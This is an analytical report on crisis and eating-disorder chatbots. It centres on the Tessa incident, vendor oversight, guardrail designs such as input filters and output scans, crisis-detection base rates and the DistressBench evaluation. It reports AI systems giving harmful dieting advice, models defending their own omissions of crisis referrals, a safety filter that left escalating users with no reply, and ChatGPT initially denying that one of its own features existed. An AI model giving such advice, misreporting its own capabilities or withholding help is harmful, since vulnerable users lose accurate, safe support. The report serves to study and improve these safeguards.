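To save money, a charity might have another language model do the rating. Wang and colleagues did this and had a clinician check 628 of the ratings. The model agreed with the clinician in 74% of cases, rated the risk too low in 18% and rated it too high in 7%. A model that underestimates risk more often than it overestimates it can help sort conversations, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a chatbot is safe to launch.

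If NEDA had carried out this plan only once, on the version from the trial, Tessa might have failed for misplaced praise, but it would probably have passed the questions about calories. Testers would have seen the dieting advice only if they had repeated the questions after the vendor changed Tessa, and NEDA says it didn't know about the change.

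## Oversight after launch: vendor changes, complaints and the power to switch off

NEDA did not know that its chatbot had changed, so it could not retest it. To oversee a live chatbot, an organisation needs to be able to see what the chatbot tells users, approve changes before they take effect, and switch it off. If it can only switch the chatbot off, it has to wait for an outsider to notice a problem, which is roughly what happened to NEDA.

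### Who could see, approve and stop

During the trial, Chan and colleagues had most of this control. They could read the conversations, and they could edit the course through the vendor's authoring tool without asking the company. But the course ran on a platform that the vendor also used for other chatbots, and the vendor's engineers had to fix anything complicated.

By 2023 Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in developing Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the chatbot for NEDA free of charge.

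| Power | Researchers, 2019–2020 | Cass, 2022–2023 | NEDA, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the conversations | Read them every month | Could search and count messages | Apparently relied on complaints and Cass's figures |
| Approve changes | Edited the course but not the platform | Changed the platform | Says nobody asked it |
| Stop the chatbot | Could switch off some features | Could switch off a feature or the whole program | Could take it off the website |

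NEDA seems to have had limited ability to monitor Tessa's conversations. When reporters asked how often Tessa had given bad advice, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, passed on a count made by the vendor, Cass. On 4 June, five days after the shutdown, she was still "waiting for an explanation" from Cass, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

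NEDA could switch off Tessa, and did so within a day of receiving Sharon Maxwell's screenshots. But this depended on someone at NEDA believing her, and a vice president had at first called her account a lie. The helpline was also about to close, so switching off the chatbot left NEDA with no interactive service. A charity can switch off a chatbot much more easily while people are still answering its helpline.

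### The 2022 upgrade

Tessa opened to the public in February 2022. Later that year Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Cass's founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", Michigan Public reported. A language model could now answer questions that the scripted version had not answered.

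Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. He also said that the feature had safeguards, in that it kept to certain topics, drew only on authoritative sources and told users to consult a professional. None of these would necessarily prevent dieting advice. An authoritative source may well recommend a calorie deficit to the general public. The feature needed a rule that took into account who was using it.

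NEDA says Cass never told it about the upgrade and that it would have refused it. Thompson said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the vendor had agreed to run the Body Positive course "with zero opportunity for generative programming". Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had written every reply in advance. She said in WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she didn't know how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot.

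Most of these accounts are compatible. A contract can let a vendor upgrade its platform without requiring it to tell the client what the upgrade contains. If this one did, Rauws was right that it covered the change, Thompson was right that nobody had told her, and Fitzsimmons-Craft was right about the version she built. But Rauws and Thompson contradict each other on whether the agreement allowed generated replies.

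The generative feature also best explains what users saw, because Tessa answered follow-up questions about weight loss in detail, which the scripted version could not do. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, a paper about a later eating disorder chatbot, likewise attributes the harmful advice to the new feature.

Rauws took about a week to confirm publicly that Cass had added generative AI to Tessa. At first, according to Thompson, he said that Cass was trying to find out "how a closed system allowed this type of content to be delivered". When The Wall Street Journal asked him whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he replied that some of its chatbots had generative AI but didn't say whether Tessa was one of them. He confirmed that it was the following week. Either Cass needed that long to find out which features were running, which would mean it had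 poor control of its own product, or Rauws already knew and left his client without an explanation during a public crisis.

Four kinds of documents would settle most of the dispute:

- The contract would show whether the vendor had promised to run only the scripted course, and whether it had to give notice of upgrades.
- Emails and release notes from 2022 would show whether Cass told anyone at NEDA.
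- A log of Tessa's settings would give the date on which the feature went live.
- The stored conversations would show which part of the system wrote each harmful reply, provided that Cass recorded this.

NEDA promised a complete investigation on 30 May 2023, but the news reports from that spring cite none of these documents.

Cass had published rules on changes years earlier. X2AI's *Ethical AI for Digital Health Organizations* (2017) says that the company keeps "AI on a leash", and that its experts review any adaptation before it takes effect and "in general" write and approve every sentence in advance. A client reading this in 2022 could reasonably have expected a scripted chatbot. But the review it describes is internal, so Cass could have followed its code and still changed Tessa without asking NEDA.

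### "Bad actors" and the 25 messages

Thompson also blamed some of the people testing Tessa, telling VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick the chatbot (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). Many people were testing it that weekend, after the news about the helpline. But nobody can trick a scripted program into giving a calorie target that isn't in its script, and Tessa gave one without being tricked. The psychologist Alexis Conason said she had asked it questions that her own clients struggled with.

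Cass found unhealthy advice in about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. Rauws gave the same percentage for how often "this feature" had broken its guidelines. But the 25,000 messages presumably included users' messages and scripted lines, so the generative feature's error rate was probably higher. If the feature wrote only 2,500 of the messages, for example, its error rate was 1%.

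A rate per message also doesn't measure how many people received bad advice. If the average visitor exchanged 20 messages with Tessa, about 1,250 people used it that weekend, and up to 25 of them (2%) got harmful advice. The share would be higher among those who asked about their weight.

Cass published no count for earlier months. In the trial, Tessa and each user exchanged about 65 messages on average. At that rate, the roughly 350 people who used Tessa in an ordinary month would have exchanged nearly 23,000 messages with it. If 0.1% of those were harmful too, Tessa sent about 23 harmful messages a month. The number may well have been lower, since ordinary users probably asked less about dieting than the weekend's testers did. Thompson cited the absence of complaints, but that is weak evidence that Tessa sent no harmful messages.

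### The earlier complaints

In October 2022, Monika Ostroff sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The text soon disappeared from the chatbot.

Nobody has admitted to writing the line. Rauws said it was "pre-scripted" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said it was not part of the program her team designed. Both could be right if it came from elsewhere on the vendor's platform. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* describes Tess, X2AI's general mental health chatbot, and lists a "Depression diet" module that gave eating tips. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a US health system had adapted Tess to help adolescents with symptoms of prediabetes manage their weight. Advice to replace chips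 with fruit would fit either use. There is no proof that the line reached Tessa this way, but Chan and colleagues had already found that keywords could trigger the vendor's other modules mid-lesson.

Rauws said that early in 2023 NEDA notified Cass of another answer that fell outside its guidelines, this one written by the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it "right away". Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Rauws declined to give details because the company's privacy policy required the user's permission. If his account is right, somebody at NEDA had seen generated text months before Maxwell did, though perhaps without knowing it was generated.

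Besides the unrelated links that the volunteer Faith Fischetti received, there were smaller signs that spring. Tessa repeatedly asked WIRED's reporter to accept its terms of service. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Tessa introduced itself to Maxwell as "an AI-powered chatbot", but this is weak evidence because companies also call scripted chatbots AI.

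Maxwell then posted screenshots on 29 May. Sharp and colleagues objected that members of the public had to raise the alarm on social media. NEDA had received at least one private warning, but NEDA and Cass both treated it as a problem with a single reply.

### Why quick fixes missed the cause

Rauws said that when users pointed out flaws, Cass could fix them in less than an hour. That may be enough for a scripted chatbot, because once staff delete a bad line, no user will see it again. But a generative chatbot has no fixed lines to delete, so if Cass blocked one answer about calories, the model could still produce the same advice in different words for the next user.

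When a chatbot sends a bad message, staff should find out where it came from, even if the chatbot is scripted. In October 2022 NEDA could have asked the researchers whether the snack advice was in the approved script. Fitzsimmons-Craft would presumably have said no, as she later did. NEDA would then have known, seven months before the shutdown, that Tessa could send text its own experts had not approved.

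NEDA could next have asked Cass what else could send such text. The reports say that Cass added the generative feature later in 2022, but not whether this was before or after Ostroff's complaint. If the feature was already live, an honest answer would have revealed it. If it was not, the complaint would still have given NEDA a good reason to require approval for future additions.

Tessa's developers had published the right advice before it opened to the public. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing to review transcripts and recording every change and the reason for it. At the speed of their own reviews, reading the conversations of 350 users a month would have taken about nine hours, which is a real burden for a small charity but much less time than it takes to run a helpline. Searching Tessa's replies for "calories" and "pounds" would have taken minutes.

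### A safeguard that refuses by default

Software can also check replies before users see them. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, proposed a safeguard for an eating disorder chatbot that works in four steps:

1. An input filter compares the user's message with a list of words and patterns, such as "lose weight" or a number followed by "calories". It blocks messages that match.
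2. A language model writes an answer, followed by a verdict on whether the answer is safe and which rules it breaks. If the request itself is harmful, the model writes no answer.
3. An output scan searches the answer for forbidden words and numbers before the user sees anything, even if the model has judged it safe.
4. The program sends the answer only if it passes every check. If the verdict is missing or unreadable, or if the scan disagrees with it, the user gets a standard refusal or the program passes the case to a person.

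Engineers call this last rule "failing closed". Tessa seems to have done the opposite and sent answers unless somebody had told it not to.

Reddy and Reddy tested parts of the design on 100 messages written by another language model, half harmful requests and half safe ones. They used Gemma 2 (2B), a small Google model, to write and judge the answers. Time and text processed are multiples of those for the unprotected chatbot.

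| Protection | Harmful requests blocked (out of 50) | Time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict safety instructions to the model | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Input filter | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate model check of the user's message | 47 or 50 (the paper gives both) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Separate model check of the draft answer | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict together | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
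| Strict instructions, input filter and both separate checks | 50 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The most useful result is that the strict instructions achieved little. A vendor that only tells a small model not to give dieting advice should expect it to give that advice anyway. Having the model judge its own answer worked much better and had little downside.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. A program that refused every message would also have scored 50 out of 50, and Reddy and Reddy recorded but didn't report how many of the 50 safe messages each version blocked. Even with no failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The harmful requests were mostly obvious ones, and the prototype had no memory of earlier messages and no way to reach a person. No version they tested combined the input filter, the joint answer and verdict, and the final scan,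 so the full design remains untested.

False alarms matter here because they can turn away frightened people. If somebody in recovery wrote, "I'm scared I'll try to lose weight again," the input filter would block the message because it contains "lose weight". The filter could also miss harmful advice. Ostroff's snack reply contains no calorie figure and none of the example phrases that Reddy and Reddy give. Only the model's verdict could have stopped it, and only if somebody had written a rule against dividing food into healthy and unhealthy.

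Reddy and Reddy also assume that Tessa was purely scripted and that bad templates produced the dieting advice, which conflicts with Cass's own account of the generative feature. Their safeguard, which has a language model judge each reply, is better suited to the Tessa that Cass described, because anyone worried about a scripted chatbot can read the script and delete the calorie targets.

Whether it "could have prevented" the incident, as they write, depends on who would have installed it. Cass ran the software, and NEDA didn't know there was anything to guard against. The output scan is still the part that would have helped most. It checks text before it reaches the user, whoever or whatever wrote it, so it works even when the client hasn't heard about an upgrade. If the scan had also alerted NEDA to every calorie target, NEDA could have learned about the generative feature from its first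 bad answer about calories.

### Contract terms and routines

The Tessa case supports putting the following terms in a charity's contract with a vendor:

- The chatbot sends only text that the charity has approved. Any generative feature stays off until the charity agrees to it by name and in writing.
- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the script, the model, its instructions or the modules it shares with other clients, and provides a test copy.
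- The vendor may remove harmful content or switch off a feature at once, but must tell the charity within a day.
- The charity can search all conversations, with names removed and with users' consent. Each reply carries a label that shows whether it came from the script, a shared module or a language model.
- The charity can switch off the generative replies, or the whole chatbot, without the vendor's help.
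- The vendor tells the charity about harmful replies that other clients have found in the same feature.

Additions can usually wait 30 days, but the vendor needs permission to remove things immediately because delaying a repair would be dangerous.

A separate switch for generative replies lets a service keep the parts that work. In January 2024 the chatbot of DPD, a UK parcel company, swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company. According to Fortune (2024), DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI element. DPD also said its chat had used AI for years, so the update may have been at fault rather than the launch. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary instead blames companies that launch such chatbots without adequate oversight.

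The duty to tell other clients matters because Cass had rolled out its AI component to chatbots besides Tessa. Sharp and colleagues asked whether the same software might be putting other groups of users at risk. A client that hears of a fault elsewhere can check its own chatbot before anyone complains.

These terms achieve little unless somebody at the charity uses them. One named person should read a sample of conversations each month, search the rest for forbidden advice, and repeat the launch tests after every change. A deputy should cover holidays, since Maxwell published her account on one. For each complaint, the reviewer should record the exact reply, which part of the system produced it, and whether that part can produce similar ones, and should keep the complaint open until the vendor has answered in writing.

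NEDA may have had little power to insist on any of this, because it paid Cass nothing. Keeping an old version of a platform for a client that doesn't pay costs the vendor money, so the vendor has a reason to run one version for everybody. A charity in that position can offer to pay for the scripted version or look for another vendor. If the vendor won't tell the charity which features are running, the charity should not offer the chatbot to people with eating disorders.

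## Getting a person in danger to a human

A user in danger needs a person, so a charity can fail them even if it has approved every line its chatbot sends. Connecting the user to a person takes four steps: noticing the danger, judging how urgent it is, offering a route to someone who can help, and confirming that this person has taken over. Counsellors on the 988 crisis line do all four.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,400 people in danger use a chatbot in a year. It detects 95% of them and judges the urgency correctly for 90% of those. Of the people it judges correctly, it offers 90% a suitable route to a person, and 30% of those offered a route use it. Only 323 of the 1,400 would then reach anyone. Perfect detection would raise that number to 340, while doubling the share who use the route would raise it to 646.

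Thirty per cent may even be too high. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that few people use crisis hotlines shown to them out of context, and that referrals placed alongside search results mostly fail to get people to call.

### What a 95% accurate detector would do at a helpline

Many people hint that they are in danger without saying so. In a test that Ajmani and colleagues describe, a user mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, listed some. Axios reported that more recent models still struggled in mpathic's 300 role plays about suicide when the signs were subtle or built up gradually.

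Even a detector that handled hints well would make many mistakes at a busy service. Suppose a helpline gets 70,000 contacts a year, about as many as NEDA's, and 2% of them come from someone in immediate danger. Suppose also that the detector correctly classifies 95% of the contacts from people in danger and 95% of the rest.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,330 | 3,430 | 4,760 |
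| No alarm | 70 | 65,170 | 65,240 |
| Total | 1,400 | 68,600 | 70,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the alarms are false. People who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The result depends heavily on what counts as danger. spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026) reports that Text About It, the Irish youth charity's 24-hour text line run with trained volunteers, coordinated 2,922 emergency interventions in its first five years. That is 1.2% of conversations, not far from the assumed 2%. But about 12% of conversations involved thoughts of suicide. If the alarm were meant to catch all of those, the same detector would give 7,980 true alarms and 3,080 false ones, and would miss 420 people. A charity therefore has to decide which conversations should trigger an alarm before it can judge a vendor's accuracy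 figure.

The conversations would add up to about one full-time job. Text About It's volunteers spent 89,019 hours supporting texters, or about 21 minutes per conversation, and at that rate 4,760 alarms would take some 1,700 hours a year. But alarms can come at any hour, and 44% of Text About It's conversations take place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, about as many as NEDA's helpline had in total. A charity that hopes to save those five salaries with a chatbot may need to hire as many people to answer its alarms.

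The 70 people the detector misses go on talking to the chatbot. The charity could make the detector more sensitive. If it then caught 99% of people in danger but wrongly flagged 15% of the others, it would miss 14 people and give 10,290 false alarms. Each extra person found would add about 120 false alarms.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm. 988 counsellors ask everybody about suicide, so a chatbot that asks someone looking for a list of clinics the same question probably does little harm, as long as it accepts the answer and returns to the clinics. A false alarm is much worse if it ends the conversation, traps the user in a loop, as happened with Tessa, or sends the police. Users who have experienced this may avoid certain words the next time, which makes real danger harder to detect.

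A sensible compromise is to let a sensitive detector trigger a question to the user, and have a person read the conversation before anything more drastic happens. That person should also see some of the conversations in which the user answered no, since the Kaiser patient who had taken an overdose answered no to a question about the previous five days.

### DistressBench: recognising a crisis and acting on it

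In October 2026 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study of what chatbots do after detecting that a user is in danger. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicidal thoughts, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis and eating disorders.

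Each conversation has a checklist of about ten things a good reply would do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians reworded almost nine in ten of the draft items and added 1,731 of their own. Twenty-five models from ten developers were each tested three times on every conversation. A panel of three language models graded the final reply each time, and agreed with clinicians somewhat more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

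The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available marks, the median model 71.4%, and the worst 41.2%. The table shows where the models gained and lost marks.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
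| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer row deserves little weight because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer item on every checklist, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply contained one. The other rows show that models are good at avoiding offence and fairly good at being kind, but worse at calming someone down or telling them where to get help.

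In the most widely reported result, models left out at least one of the helping actions the clinician had asked for in 35.3% of the 36,337 conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. Most of these incomplete conversations still pointed the user to help. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. If the sample is typical, a model that fully recognised a crisis offered no route to human help about 2% of the time. TIME's summary of Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, therefore overstates the result by presenting it as a frequent failure to refer users to resources.

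Incomplete advice can still be dangerous. In 8% of the sample, none of the help offered was adequate for the risk. For example, someone who has just taken an overdose needs an ambulance before they need someone to talk to, and OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* gives the same advice. A reply that recommended only a crisis line would delay the ambulance.

The models also did no better as the danger grew, though a service would want the fewest omissions at the most urgent moments. They received 70.0% of the marks when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. One company's safety filter was also poorly targeted. It left the user with no reply in 34.2% of conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

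Some of the lost marks reflect the scoring method. Only the final reply counted, and in about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to a human earlier and didn't repeat it, though a real user could scroll up to find it. Longer replies also scored higher, even though a frightened person may not read them in full. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, more than twice as many as the median model, and would fall from first to seventh place after an adjustment for length.

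Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that included what the models had left out of their own, and the models mostly preferred their own. When the omission concerned a source of help, they explicitly defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time. The checklists may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a user who is sad but safe doesn't always need a hotline number. But a charity has no reason to leave that decision to a model. Its clinicians can choose which answers require which service, and the charity can put the number in a fixed message that appears whatever the model writes.

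Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems and published the results in August 2026. It found that newer models helped users connect with human support more often than older ones did, and it found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Mental health experts who spoke to NPR (2026) in July also thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer over the previous year.

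Transluce also compared the public apps with the versions that developers build on. The apps were not generally safer, except that they show banners with crisis services. A charity whose vendor builds on a developer version therefore has to add that banner itself.

### A phone number is not a hand-off

None of these simulations could test whether a human took over, because no human was there to do so. ChatGPT can show a user in distress a local crisis line and let them contact it with one click, using listings from the company ThroughLine. This is much better than a generic suggestion to seek help. But OpenAI does not pass the conversation to the crisis line or take part in what follows, and it advises people who find the line busy to keep trying. The user has to make contact, wait, and explain everything again, and nobody finds out if they close the window instead.

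In a hand-off, the service connects the user to a person. A responder on duty accepts the user, sees what triggered the alarm, and writes the first message. The chatbot stays in the conversation until then. If no one accepts within about two minutes, the service alerts a supervisor, tells the user honestly about the delay, and gives them a crisis number to use in the meantime. The charity should ask users at the start whether staff may read their messages in an emergency, because it is hard to weigh that question during one.

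When a chatbot passes on why it flagged someone, it also helps a busy crisis line decide whom to answer first. Shout, a British text line, prioritises texters with severe or urgent needs as demand rises, according to Imperial College London. Someone who was only given a phone number starts at the back of the queue and has to explain the urgency themselves.

The difference matters most for people who hide their distress from everyone else. Sophie, a 29-year-old American, told a ChatGPT persona she called Harry that she planned to kill herself, and she later did. The Irish news site The Journal, drawing on an essay by her mother, reports that the chatbot advised her to seek professional help but did not alert any service to her plan. A human therapist would generally have had to consider raising an alert, though nobody can know whether one would have saved her.

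### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI has since added a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring picks up signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that asks them to check in but includes no part of the chat.

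The human review is essential at this scale. According to Ajmani and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that was right 95% of the time would also flag some 40 million others each week, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. A small team could not review all those alarms, even if only a fraction of the flagged users had named a contact. The real detector must therefore raise far fewer false alarms, perhaps by ignoring all but the clearest signs. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many people the detector misses.

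Few users may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. The producer Megan Lim opened her first ChatGPT account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026). The app prompted her to choose a voice but never mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only after the reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, insisted. Chatterjee, her editor and several other regular users had never received a notice about the feature either.

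This was a small, informal check, and Lim seems to have been using voice mode, where OpenAI says the feature doesn't yet work. OpenAI also told NPR that adoption was good, without giving numbers, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to somebody who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That could be too late to help that night, because the feature does nothing until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

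The psychologist Ursula Whiteside held focus groups with members of her organisation's peer support groups who had lived through suicidal crises. They asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that this would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. This limitation is especially serious for a chatbot, because some of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI to avoid burdening anyone.

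Trusted Contact also doesn't complete a hand-off. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond straight away. The sample notification tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. That is fair to a friend, but it means nobody has taken charge. The process ends when the message is sent, and OpenAI describes no step in which the contact confirms that they have reached the user. A charity that can put a trained responder on duty shouldn't copy this arrangement.

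### The lines at the other end

General chatbots now rely on human services to give help that chatbots cannot. In October 2026 the helpline spunout reported that more young people were coming to it on the advice of AI chatbots, "at a higher rate of distress" (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). Responders need longer to calm these conversations, and they bring in the emergency services when they cannot.

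This doesn't show that chatbots made anyone worse. If they give out the number mainly to people in serious distress, the people they refer will be more distressed than those who saw it on a poster in a school corridor. It may even be a good sign that the chatbots detect this distress and that some people act on the advice. A more worrying possibility is that young people stay with a chatbot for weeks and get worse before they contact a person. spunout could check this by asking texters how long they had discussed the problem with a chatbot.

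Either way, the line has more work. Text About It averaged 135 conversations a day, which took about 48 hours of volunteers' time. Suppose chatbots sent it another 20 people a day and each needed 40 minutes. Conversations would rise by 15% and volunteers' hours by 28%. Ireland's health service funds the line, so the public would have to pay for the extra hours or texters would have to wait longer. In the line's first five years, 86% of texters reached someone in under five minutes.

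Successful referrals could overwhelm crisis lines worldwide. If one in ten of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users in OpenAI's estimate contacted a crisis line, that would mean 120,000 contacts a week, compared with about 140,000 for the entire 988 network. Demand is probably still growing. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told nobody, so the chatbot's referral may be the only one some of them get.

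Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* attributes some of the growing reliance on chatbots in Britain to long waits for health services. If a person turns to a chatbot because no human was available, and the chatbot gives them the number of a busy line, they still have no human to talk to.

A charity that closes its human line while keeping a chatbot makes this worse, because it removes the place its own chatbot should send people. Other lines then have to take the referrals. The 4,760 alarms a year in the example above would hardly add to the workload of a network as large as 988, but a small specialist line staffed by therapists would have to handle 13 more people a day, most of them not in danger.

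Before closing its own line, the charity should get another line to agree in writing to take its referrals. The agreement should state how many people to expect, at what hours, and from which countries and age groups. It should also state who pays for the extra staff and name the person who checks that each referral arrived. If no line will agree, the charity needs to keep enough of its own responders to answer the alarms.

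## Does it matter that the listener is human?

A charity that keeps a few responders to answer alarms still leaves most conversations to its chatbot. People who object to this tend to combine three separate claims: that people write better replies, that knowing a person is there helps regardless of what they write, and that users have a right to know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A chatbot could write kinder messages than any volunteer and still leave users feeling alone, and users who liked its messages might still have been deceived about who wrote them.

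### Who writes the more compassionate reply?

Experiments have given little support to the claim that people write better replies than chatbots. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) recruited 556 people online to read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. The raters scored each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better of the two.

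| Who wrote the human replies | Raters | Did raters know which was AI? | AI's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 5 of 10 online writers | 54 | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| The same writers | 197 | Half of them | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 5 crisis line volunteers | 247 | Half of them | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis line volunteers | 58 | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The crisis volunteers came from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, which train them to take calls from people in psychological crisis. In the larger experiment that used their replies, the AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' among raters who didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points higher among raters who did. The raters who knew still chose the AI's reply 62% of the time.

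None of these raters had asked for help. They judged single written replies to someone else's experience, while the volunteers normally work by phone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask another question. The raters also found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than the online writers'. This may be because crisis training mostly teaches skills that a compassion score doesn't measure, such as how to ask about suicide.

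But results were similar when people judged how a reply made them feel. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for victims of verbal harassment, participants' average score for feeling heard was 5.43 after AI replies, 4.39 after replies from untrained people and 4.15 after replies from human experts.

AI's lead over humans in empathy ratings depends on who wrote the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, first compared AI replies with those of five student research assistants, who each wrote 40. In one experiment, readers rated the AI's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. When the researchers switched to human replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the lead fell to 0.18 points.

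An AI model from 2024 could therefore write a consoling paragraph at least as well as most people, and newer models are probably no worse. A helpline that wants to keep its volunteers needs a reason other than how well they word their replies.

### Suggestions for human helpers

AI can also suggest wording to a person who still decides what to send. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested this with 300 users of TalkLife, a site where people with mental health problems support one another. After a short lesson on empathy, each participant answered ten real posts. A program called HAILEY offered 139 of the participants sentences to insert or substitute, which they could accept, rewrite or ignore.

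Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and rated them equal the rest of the time. A separate program that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the others 1.48, an increase of about 20%. The increase was almost 39% for participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies.

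These are useful gains, but the scores were still low. The original TalkLife replies to the same posts averaged 1.11. Participants who wrote without AI scored 0.37 points higher than that, a larger improvement than the 0.29 points HAILEY added. Some of the 0.37-point difference probably reflects who volunteered for the study, but a charity should at least try a short lesson before it buys software.

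The trial doesn't show that AI suggestions help people in crisis. Sharma and colleagues sensibly ran it outside the live site and filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, though one got through because the writer had typed "c u t". The people who had written the posts didn't rate the replies, so nobody knows whether the assisted replies would have made them feel better.

One participant complained that HAILEY's suggestions "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A tired helper who accepts such a suggestion falsely claims to have had the same experience as the distressed person, in the kind of support where shared experience matters most.

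### The same words with a different label

People who contacted NEDA's helpline often asked, "are you a real person, or are you a robot?" Helpline associate Abbie Harper recalled this in Wells's radio report, *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders*, and said no one was ever disappointed to find a person. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves, and Harper thought this helped them connect with callers.

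Harper knew what callers asked, but she heard only from people who had chosen a human helpline, and she was about to lose her job. Her account also does not separate the value of being human from the value of having had an eating disorder, which not every volunteer has. A recovered volunteer helps partly by showing a caller who has never told anyone about the illness that people get better. A chatbot can truthfully write that many people recover, but it has no recovery of its own to offer as evidence.

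Researchers can test whether belief in a human listener matters by itself if they keep the words the same and change only the label. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. These replies lost some of their value when participants suspected that the supposed person had used AI.

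Labeling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed understanding, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* The label did matter for replies that expressed shared feelings or care. Some participants even chose to wait for a person who would read their story but send no reply, a choice that better wording cannot explain.

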